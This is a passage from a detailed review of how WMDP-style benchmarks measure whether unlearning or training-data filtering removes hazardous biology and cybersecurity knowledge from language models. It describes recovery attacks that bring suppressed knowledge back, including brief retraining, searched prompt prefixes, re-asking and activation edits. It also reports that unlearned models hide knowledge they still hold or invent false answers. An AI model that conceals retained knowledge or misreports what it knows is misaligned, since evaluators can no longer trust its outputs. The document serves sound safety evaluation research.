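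To distinguish shortcuts from inferring the missing question, Balepur and colleagues had three leading models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model compared each guess with the real question, and the researchers counted a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess was wrong. Under this rule, the share of suspect questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 83% to 6%.

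That correction is very large, but it may not apply to WMDP, which was not among the 12 benchmarks they audited. They also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so the models may have recovered some of the missing questions from memory instead of working them out. The comparison model's judgments matched those of human judges in 82% of the cases they checked, so the 6% is approximate.

A model can sometimes answer a WMDP question from the options alone because it knows the subject. Suppose the four options are statements about the town of Marrowby, and only one is true. Someone who grew up there could pick it out without seeing the question. Some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed may be of this kind, so the robust set may leave out some fair tests of biology along with the questions that can be guessed from superficial cues. The longest-option rule is clearer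 evidence of such cues, since it requires no biology and still scores 46%. The three models scored only four to nine points higher. Length could account for most of their success, though we can't tell from their scores alone what cue they used.

Poor writing can also lower scores. Balepur and colleagues checked questions against 19 rules that educators use, covering faults such as vague wording and implausible wrong answers. Across the 12 benchmarks, the models they tested averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. Some of that gap may exist because the badly written questions were also harder in substance. But a model can miss a question because it is unclear, and automatic grading counts that error as missing knowledge.

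### Reading off the answer by letter or by text

A model's score also depends on how the program decides which option it has chosen. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, write out two reasonable rules. The letter rule is the usual one for WMDP:

choose the letter ℓ from A, B, C and D with the highest P(ℓ | question and options)

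The text rule ignores the letters. The program shows only the question and asks how probable the model finds the words of each answer:

choose the answer *a* with the highest (1/|*a*|) × log P(*a* | question)

Here |*a*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token added, and a long answer would almost always score lower than a short one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by |*a*| gives an average per token, which largely removes the bias against long answers.

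The two rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose the question is "What grows on the hill above Marrowby?", the right answer is C, and each word is one token.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each word in turn | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Heather | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| B. Apple trees | 0.20 | 0.05, 0.80 | −1.61 |
| C. Blue orchids planted by monks | 0.60 | 0.001, 0.30, 0.02, 0.50, 0.05 | −3.14 |
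| D. Wheat | 0.10 | 0.03 | −3.51 |

The letter rule picks C and marks the model right, while the text rule picks B, whose average is closest to zero, and marks the model wrong. The model may recognise the orchids when they are listed but be unable to come up with them itself, or it may know nothing about Marrowby and have chosen the longest option. The text rule also has a weakness, visible in row B. "Trees" is so predictable after "apple" that it raises the average of an answer the model had little reason to prefer.

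Scoring each answer separately in this way is called cloze scoring. It doesn't work for questions that make sense only when the options appear together, such as those with "all of the above" as an option or those that ask which of several things is the worst. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such biology questions and kept the other 1,076 as a second repaired set. They drew this set from the full test, so it can still include questions whose right answer stands out, but the model being tested cannot compare the options because it is never shown them together.

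The letter rule tests recognition, while the text rule comes closer to testing whether the model would produce the answer unprompted. While designing their unlearning method, Sondej and Yang trained a model to assign lower probability to the words of the right answer. It largely stopped recalling the answer but could still pick it out in multiple choice. They consider recognition much less harmful than recall. That seems right when the user is a novice with no idea where to start, but less so when the user has narrowed a problem to a few possibilities and wants to know which is correct.

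The choice of scoring rule can change which safety method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better with cloze scoring. Feng and colleagues also found that further training restored much more of an unlearned model's score under the letter rule than under the text rule.

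In one stricter version of the letter rule that Feng and colleagues tried, the right letter has to be more probable than every other token in the model's vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Zephyr-7B). A damaged model whose most probable next token is gibberish fails this test, even if it passes the ordinary one.

### Does the forget set contain the answers?

The biology forget set plausibly contains the answers to WMDP's biology questions, because it includes papers that the question writers used. The cybersecurity forget set came from a keyword search of GitHub, so it may not cover the facts needed to answer the cybersecurity questions.

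Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, examined what WMDP questions test besides hazardous knowledge after their unlearning method did poorly on the cybersecurity questions. In each forget text, SHRED finds the words to which the model assigns the lowest probability, such as names and dates, and trains the model to stop producing them. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only about three to five points. Hu and colleagues had an obvious interest in finding that the benchmark partly explained this result, but they published enough detail for others to judge the argument.

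A search of the forget set for the longer words in each right answer, those of at least seven characters, found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Even a match may come from a passage on a different subject. For one question about locations in a computer's memory, the matching word was "address", and the passage containing it was about the addresses of network hardware.

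Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches closely and judged four to be coincidences like this one. In the fifth, the forget set covered how to use a command with one setting, and the question was about the same command with a different setting. The passage didn't state the answer, but a model could work it out by analogy. From this they estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set.

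Five matches are far too few to support that estimate. One success in five is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 72%. The share of cybersecurity questions covered would then be between almost none and a third. The five were also the first the search found, not a random sample. The arithmetic is slightly off too, since a fifth of 46.1% is about 9%.

The true figure could be higher than 46.1%, which Hu and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Their search misses answers made up of short words or numbers, as well as passages that explain the right idea in different words. Having people who know the subject check a random sample of a hundred questions would give a much better estimate.

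The content of the questions is stronger evidence of a mismatch. In WMDP's first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (49%) required the model to interpret low-level machine instructions, program functions or records of network traffic. That share may have changed when the maintainers removed the longest questions. Many of these questions can't be answered by looking up a fact. A harmless version would show a short program that starts with the number 3, doubles it and adds 1, does the same again, and prints the result. A model finds the answer, 15, by following the steps. Removing documents about programming would not remove the answer, because those documents don't contain it.

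Researchers who want to test only the recall of facts have to discard much of the benchmark. Sondej and Yang started with a subset from which earlier researchers had removed skill-based and duplicate questions. They then dropped questions with long answers, which consisted mostly of harmless words, and questions whose answer was "all of the above" or "none of the above". This left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions, and they used even fewer in their experiments because their model did not know all the answers.

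### Losing facts and losing a field

Hu and colleagues conclude that the cybersecurity questions measure ability in a field rather than memory of the forget set. Their sample is weak, but the conclusion fits the make-up of the questions. It also fits Li and colleagues' aim of removing a whole field, for which a test that goes beyond the forget set is an advantage. Such a test is a poor choice for a newspaper that wants a model to forget its articles but keep all other knowledge of the events they describe.

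A low score alone does not show whether a model has lost its knowledge of a subject or its ability to respond coherently about it. For example, two models might both fail a quiz about the town of Marrowby, one because it has forgotten the town's history but still reads normally, and the other because it produces nonsense whenever the town comes up. If both were given a guidebook to Marrowby, only the first could use it to answer the quiz.

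Li and colleagues' results suggest that their method caused the broader kind of loss, which went well beyond dangerous facts but did not extend to biology as a whole. In the first version of their paper, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, although those questions cover introductory material that the model was supposed to keep. Its college biology score fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%.

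Sondej and Yang matched the forget set to the test almost perfectly. For each WMDP question they chose, they had a language model write simple sentences stating the tested fact, then used three of those sentences for unlearning. A low score therefore means that the model has lost those particular facts, or at least no longer gives them, but it is weak evidence about what else the model knows in the field. Sondej and Yang note that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean removing orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains.

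It is hard to remove even a single fact without affecting others. When Sondej and Yang compared the parameter changes that ordinary unlearning makes for different sentences, they found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. The model does mostly the same computation when it reads either sentence, and the training changed the shared part. Unlearning can likewise lower WMDP scores on questions that the forget set never covered. Researchers could measure this by reporting separate scores for questions whose answers are in the forget set and questions whose answers aren't. If both scores fell equally, the method would have damaged the model's ability in the field, whether or not it had also removed the facts.

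## Does a low WMDP score show that the knowledge is gone?

A model that scores 25% on WMDP may have no knowledge of the subject, as if it had never been trained on it. It may instead retain the knowledge but suppress it, computing the answer internally without outputting it. Or the model may stop working properly whenever the subject comes up, whether or not it retains the knowledge.

Further training or a well-chosen prompt may bring out suppressed knowledge or repair a disrupted model, but neither can recover knowledge that is absent.

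Real models can be in a mixture of these conditions. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which reports work from the summer of 2024, describes RMU as flooding a model's activations with "junk" when the model reads hazardous text, making its output incoherent. Clearing the junk mostly restored coherence and recovered much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all. The rest may be gone, or the junk may not have been fully cleared.

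### What a relearning test measures

In a relearning test, researchers train a model a little further after unlearning and score it again. If its score rises faster than that of a model learning the subject from scratch with the same training, the knowledge was probably still in the parameters.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result. According to Feng and colleagues, the original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Unlearning with RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, and further training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

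The model regained 94% of the points it had lost, or more than 400 right answers. Five examples can't contain the answers to 400 questions, and these came from material that was supposed to be harmless, so most of what the model regained must already have been in it. The speed of the recovery also suggests disruption, since a small repair to how the model processes biology text would restore many answers at once.

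Some of the regained points may not reflect hazardous knowledge, though. A model that works properly again can also use shortcuts again, and O'Brien and colleagues' models scored about 40% without having seen most of the hazardous text. If a repaired model without the hazardous knowledge would also score 40%, about 10 of the 32.5 regained points can be explained without that knowledge, which leaves more than 20 that require it.

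Relearning tests are harder to interpret when the extra training includes hazardous facts, because the researchers may be teaching the model the answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 to prevent this. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that nobody could guess from those. For example, knowing when a town's bridge opened doesn't help anyone date a fire at its mill. If retraining a model on the bridge's opening date also brings back the date of the fire, the fire's date must have survived somewhere in the parameters.

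Their summary, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes how they kept the two groups of facts apart. One dataset consisted of major events and their years. For MMLU, they never put questions from the same subject in both groups. For WMDP, they removed questions that tested skill or repeated a fact, since a fact that appeared in both groups would have given the answer away. None of the unlearning methods they tried removed a significant fraction of the information. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the recovered accuracy as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. For a model that started at 60% on a four-option test, that would be about 79% of its original above-chance score.

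### When the test teaches the subject

Feng and colleagues object that a score after retraining reflects both knowledge that survived unlearning and knowledge gained from the retraining. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, for which they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so its original training data could not have included these authors. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it scored significantly higher on questions that were not in its training set.

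There was no lost knowledge to recover, so the improvement must have come from the training. Feng and colleagues attribute it to accidental patterns throughout the benchmark. Practice with the four-option format might also have helped. In either case, a researcher who ran the same test on an unlearned model could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

Researchers can separate surviving knowledge from what retraining teaches by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model goes from 26% to 50% on a Marrowby quiz after retraining, and a model that never read about Marrowby goes from 25% to 38%. The second model gained 13 points without any earlier knowledge, so only about 11 of the first model's 24 points are evidence that knowledge survived. The objection that retraining itself raises the score is serious for tests that retrain on hundreds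 of questions in the same format as the final quiz. It applies much less to the result of Łucki and colleagues, because five examples can teach a model little.

Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from running text, and retrained each on both kinds of material. Scores tended to recover after fewer examples when the retraining material had the same form as the unlearning material. A weak recovery may therefore mean only that the retraining material had a different form from the unlearning material.

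### How much a prompt can carry

Other recovery tests don't change the model's parameters. A program searches for text that, when placed before each question, makes the unlearned model answer correctly. Li and colleagues tried a search of this kind on two questions and got only gibberish. Łucki and colleagues used a stronger version, which produced a 100-token string from fewer than ten example questions. With this string added, an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on WMDP biology.

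Feng and colleagues ask whether such a string could work as a hidden answer key. They measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to specify one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the biology test has just under 1,300 questions. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits.

information needed ≈ 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

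information available ≈ 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits

The string is long enough to hold the answers, with more room to spare than Feng and colleagues calculated. Their first figure is too high because it includes bits for right answers that guessing would supply. An answer key to 520 of the questions would take 1,040 bits. Blind guessing on the other 780 would add 195 right answers, for a total of 715, or 55%.

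The string has room for an answer key, but that doesn't show it contains one. The search would have needed a source for the answers, and it used fewer than ten example questions. The answers to nine questions amount to only 18 bits. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original, which still had the biology knowledge, so more information could have leaked in that way. Even so, it is hard to see how activations on a few questions would reveal the answers to hundreds of others. To use the key, the model would also have to match each question to the right part of a code it had never been trained to decode.

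Feng and colleagues trained a copy of the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string of text. When they put the string in front of the questions for the ordinary model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This shows that a string can raise the score of a model that has not been through unlearning, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that a model has recovered lost knowledge. It is weak evidence about the earlier result, because Feng and colleagues ran their search on a model that had been trained on the test answers, and Łucki and colleagues did not. The string might also have made a small model better at multiple choice in general, rather than carrying answers, since always picking the longest option already scores 46% on this test. Repeating the search with a copy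 that had never been trained on the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

A bigger limitation of the recovered scores is that they depend on how the test collects the model's answers. With a string from the search, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues found that the string barely improved the written answers. The 26.3% doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing, because a model that writes its answer without seeing the options doesn't have a one-in-four chance of being right. But a researcher who looked only at the letter probabilities would have reported an almost complete recovery.

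Feng and colleagues want researchers to state how much information a recovery test feeds into the model and to report results in several answer formats. They also recommend a measure that takes the length of the prompt into account:

compression ratio = tokens in a text / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it

If a 12-token prompt makes a model reproduce a 60-token paragraph about Marrowby, the ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens is 5. The prompt is probably too short to contain the paragraph, so most of the paragraph must come from the model. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low ratio is only weak evidence that it succeeded, because a model can retain a fact without being able to reproduce the passage it came from.

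### Answers that survive inside the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026) worked with the AI company Anthropic to look for surviving knowledge in publicly available models that had been through unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

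According to 新智元, researchers compared the usual letter scores with the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. Some models scored close to 25% by letter. Yet 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The same report describes signs of both suppression and disruption. After reverse training, NPO (negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of reverse training) and two other methods, the right answer seemed to form partway through the model's layers and then be overridden near the end. In other models, cybersecurity text triggered a disruption of the computation. The methods that looked most successful by letter score belonged to this second group. For two methods, including CUT, cancelling a single shift in the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer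 ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Those are large effects, and a model that had lost the facts should not show them. But they don't prove that every surviving answer came from the forget set, because that set may never have covered many of the cybersecurity questions. The nine models that did not pass 50% are hard to classify, because a badly disrupted model might rank the answers wrongly even if it still had the facts.

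### Asking the question twice

The simplest recovery test is to ask the model to reconsider its answer. Pan and Wang (2026) did this with WMDP's biology questions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They didn't tell the unlearned model whether its first answer was right, and they scored its second answer. The request contains no biology and no hint, so the objection that the test supplies the answers largely doesn't apply.

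| Method | Llama-3-8B, first → second answer | Zephyr-7B, first → second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66.9% → 65.5% | 62.8% → 55.3% |
| Reverse training | 25.0% → 41.5% | 24.9% → 28.9% |
| NPO | 24.9% → 47.8% | 24.7% → 25.1% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 25.4% → 52.8% | 25.5% → 36.6% |
| RMU | 26.9% → 26.8% | 32.1% → 29.2% |

With NPO and training on the retain set, Llama's above-chance share rose from almost nothing to 37% after one neutral request. Zephyr recovered much less, and nothing after NPO alone. The results for NPO therefore depend heavily on which model is tested.

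Pan and Wang also told models when their first answer was wrong. A model that guesses blindly gets 25% right the first time and a third of the rest on the second attempt, so the baseline for those scores is 50% instead of 25%. When Pan and Wang also barred the model from repeating its answer, Llama after reverse training correctly answered 67.5% of the questions it had just missed, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining options.

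The first-round scores suggest why a model might know the answers to so many questions it has just failed. Five of the unlearned models got either 317 or 318 of the 1,273 questions right, as they would if each gave the same letter every time. A model that always answers B would score close to chance however much biology it knows, and would start to use that knowledge once B was no longer an option. If that happened here, the unlearning mainly stopped the models from selecting the right answer, rather than removing their knowledge of it.

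RMU showed the opposite pattern. When Pan and Wang told the RMU version of Llama that an answer was wrong, it changed only 18% of those answers, while the original model changed nearly all of them. With its first answer barred, it got 36.8% right, only slightly better than guessing. Pan and Wang suspect that the model has become rigid around the subject rather than lost the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' relearning result supports this, since an RMU model recovered nearly all its biology score after five examples. A model can pass one recovery test and fail another, so passing one doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

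Earlier conversation can have a similar effect. Pan and Wang had models answer a series of unrelated questions, with corrections, before a single WMDP question. Llama's biology accuracy rose even when the earlier exchange was neither about biology nor in multiple-choice form. For Zephyr, earlier multiple-choice questions helped most, even when they were about sociology. A model can't learn biology from sociology questions, so these gains are better evidence of suppressed ability than gains after other WMDP questions would be.

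### The invented authors again

On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research published *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, which describes a study with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The study used TOFU, not WMDP, and involved no hazardous knowledge. In the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's 200 invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, to make it forget two of those authors.

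The usual TOFU measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the other authors. Higher values mean the two models are harder to tell apart. Three of the methods scored above 0.91, and RMU scored 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then asked 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, from plain restatement to role play, and used a second model to revise prompts that failed. A third model rated how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

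By this count, prompts recovered information in 72.8% of cases after NPO and 84.3% after RMU, with the other two methods in between. The rate before unlearning was 87.5%. These figures lack a comparison with a model that never learned about these authors, whose rate would probably be well above zero. In one example, a prompt recovers the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the surname.

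The judge also sometimes scored wrong answers too high. In TOFU, the same author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. One model replied that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave this answer 0.739. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but counting wrong answers as recoveries would narrow the gap between the models' scores before and after unlearning.

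Other replies are much harder to explain by guesswork. One named the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, as the author's award, and another repeated a long sentence about the second author's parents almost word for word. Some of the information clearly survived. The study is less convincing on its main claim, that clever prompting exposes what ordinary questions miss. Even the plainest prompt style, which asked for a factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Much of the contrast may therefore come from replacing a statistical comparison with a judge that reads the replies, not from the prompts.

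Translating the questions exposed far less. Gupta and colleagues asked them in seven other languages and found leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3%. But they detected leaks by measuring how much a reply's wording overlapped with the English reference answer, which could miss a correct answer written in Japanese or Arabic.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppressed behaviour from genuine forgetting. The closest thing to a model known to lack the knowledge is one that was never trained on the material, such as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. These models also resist later retraining better than unlearned ones.

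### Models that misreport what they have lost

A model that had cleanly lost a subject would ideally reply that it doesn't know. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods for this behavior, using WMDP biology to measure forgetting, and none met their standard. The "lie" in the title means false or inconsistent output, with or without intent to deceive. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO produced repeated symbols.

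Both replies would count as successful forgetting on a test scored only for the right answer. But they are very different to a user, because the invented description looks like knowledge.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether refusals last. They asked each question again after a refusal and calculated:

stable refusal rate = share refused the first time × share of those refused again

If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about Marrowby and then answers 15 of those 60 on the second request, it has refused 45 questions both times, so its stable refusal rate is 45%. Models trained to refuse with one method refused often but still did well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which shows that they still had the knowledge they were refusing to give.

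Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to let models report ignorance, and several models chose it often. Models unlearned by methods related to reverse training kept choosing the fifth option when its text was changed to "I like the weather in California". Their preference fell to about chance when the option moved to a random position each time, so they had been favouring a position on the list, and the option's text hardly mattered.

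Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which further trains an RMU model to refuse questions about the material it was trained to forget. On open-ended questions, its stable refusal rate was nearly double that of the next-best method. Users would be better off with refusals than with invented facts, but these refusals result from training the model to refuse, so they are not evidence that the model's biology knowledge is gone.

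## What do the benchmarks show when hazardous text is left out of training?

An unlearned model once had the hazardous knowledge, so it may still have some of it even if it scores low. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing hazardous documents before training. Researchers train one model from scratch on the filtered text and another on the full text. If the models have the same design and are trained on the same amount of text, any sizeable difference in their scores should come from the missing documents.

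The filtered model also gives unlearning research a missing baseline, the score of a working model that was never trained on the subject. That score is a better target for unlearning than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Few groups publish such comparisons. Stella Biderman, who worked on the main experiment described here, told Fortune (2025) that the work costs too much for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that the companies that can afford it keep quiet about how they prepare their training text.

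### Two models, one with the hazardous papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from a general text collection, and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist material.

To find the hazardous documents, the team had a language model compile a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched the training text for those terms. The strong filter removed every document this search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the last phase.

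A word list can't distinguish a dangerous paper from a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens, so the team trained a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. They used about 198,000 labelled examples. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject and not just the style of a scientific paper. The weak filter used only the word list in the main phase and added the classifier in the last phase, where the filter removed 4.96% of documents. Even when the team applied the classifier in both phases, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

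The table gives the results in per cent. The two WMDP columns use the repaired biology sets, from which O'Brien and colleagues removed many guessable or unsuitable questions. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing a plausible continuation.

| Filter | WMDP, robust multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
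|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

All three filtered models score at chance level with cloze scoring, but nine or ten points above chance in multiple choice. In multiple choice, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score and the weak filter removed 50%, even though the weak filter left more documents in. With 868 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the scores in the table don't show which filter works better.

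Hazardous text that the filters missed could explain some of the remaining multiple-choice points, but it would probably have raised the cloze scores too. Clues in the answer options are a more likely explanation. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions still averaged about 30% on this set without seeing the questions. General knowledge of biology could explain much of the rest, because someone who knows the basics can often rule out an option or two.

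The general scores barely changed except on LAMBADA, where the model trained with the weak filter scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would help with that. Some of the gain may be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table mean little, including the strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU. That loss could also be real, since the word list removed a good deal of harmless text on medicine and biology.

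The team also had to repeat a little of the filtered models' training text to reach 550 billion tokens, but this second difference from the unfiltered model seems too small to matter much. A more serious limit is that the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. These models are weak, and a stronger one might infer more of the answers from the remaining text.

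### Why the scoring rule changes the winner

In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering in multiple choice and slightly worse with cloze scoring.

The most likely reason is that a filtered model can still process biology text normally. Given four options, it can rule out one that contradicts a school textbook, or favor the longest, and so score in the mid-thirties without the hazardous facts. A circuit-broken model is worse at this because its processing breaks down when the subject comes up. Cloze scoring removes the options, so the filtered model has to assign high probability to the right words without seeing them listed, and it was never trained on most of the papers in which those words occur together. The circuit-broken model was trained on those papers, and traces of them may survive the circuit breaking.

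If this is right, circuit breaking may have lowered the multiple-choice score only by damaging the model's ability to use the options, without reducing its knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the activations that would help the models answer 32 practice questions, then tried the same changes on other questions. For the filtered models, this worked surprisingly well in multiple choice but failed with cloze scoring. If the changes had recovered biology knowledge, both scores should have risen. The team suspects that the changes instead brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

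Such tricks may also have skewed the results of an attempt to improve on filtering. The team reasoned that a model taught falsehoods about hazardous biology might be harder to retrain than one taught nothing about it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers, once with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with constant detours into school-level cell biology. Models trained on the rewritten papers seemed slightly slower to learn the real material later. But their WMDP scores often rose, perhaps because the models had become better at using cues in the questions.

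Even if the models had learned the false facts, the test might have missed it. Suppose a rewritten history says that Marrowby's bridge opened in 1890, and the quiz options are 1902, 1911, 1923 and 1934. A model that believes the false date won't find it among the options, so it guesses and scores the same as a model that knows nothing. Adding 1890 to the options would show whether the model believed it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the errors were inconsistent with each other because Claude rewrote each paper separately, which left the models no coherent false account to learn.

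### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering has a much clearer advantage when someone trains the model further. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the forget-set papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with other safeguards.

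This training does teach the subject, so the important measure is how fast the score rises. An RMU model regained nearly all its biology score after five harmless examples, which are far too few to teach it the subject.

The team also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches almost none of the hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly began answering WMDP questions correctly again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is about the most direct evidence these benchmarks can give that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, whereas filtering had kept the models from learning it.

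Filtering may not be expensive to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one of these long training runs at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training text. They cite the $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on WMDP, but that figure includes writing the questions, and the biology papers came from a public database, so an attacker might spend much less. An attacker who needs truly dangerous material could also spend more, because it is harder to find and recognise.

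### Closed book and open book

A filtered model lacks the facts, but it can use them if someone supplies them. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The model sees only the question and its options in the closed-book version of the test, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

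The filtered models did well when the prompt included the answer. The circuit-broken models did badly even then, because a model can use the text it is given only if it still reads normally.

WMDP is a closed-book test, so it measures only what a model has stored. That was reasonable when models answered from memory, but the test covers less of the risk when a model can search the web or its user can paste in a paper.

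O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. An expert would gain little from having an abstract explained, but someone who can't follow a virology paper might gain a lot. The open-book test doesn't show how much a model would help, because finding an answer in a single abstract is about the easiest way to use a document. A model that can do this may still be unable to combine several papers or notice an error in one.

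Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied abstracts, as intended. No combination of safeguards withstood further training and open-book access together. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could benefit from the open-book result by training a filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted researchers.

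### Does filtering work in other models?

At about the same time, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran their own comparison in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a small language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch. WMDP accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, and scores on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly.

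Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because the score fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. But the unfiltered model's score was less than 12% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so the result is weak evidence about models that can answer most of the questions. The team also chose its filter and threshold after seeing the WMDP results for several of each, so the published drop is probably a little larger than a fresh test would show.

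Of the classifiers they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of harmful content was best at sorting harmful documents from harmless ones. But when they added it to the small model as a second step, the WMDP score was slightly higher than with no filtering. The sorting test had used documents written by language models, and real training text is probably different enough to cause errors in a classifier that does well on them. To judge a filter, researchers therefore have to train a model on the filtered text and test it, not just measure the filter's accuracy on labelled examples.

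Filtering has so far had a bigger effect on larger models, even though they might be expected to infer more of the missing information. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that this hurt performance on the unwanted subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

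Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere found the same pattern in protein models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, much as language models learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Protein models can't answer questions, so one test measured the correlation between each model's ranking of the effects of mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

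| Gain in correlation from smallest to largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

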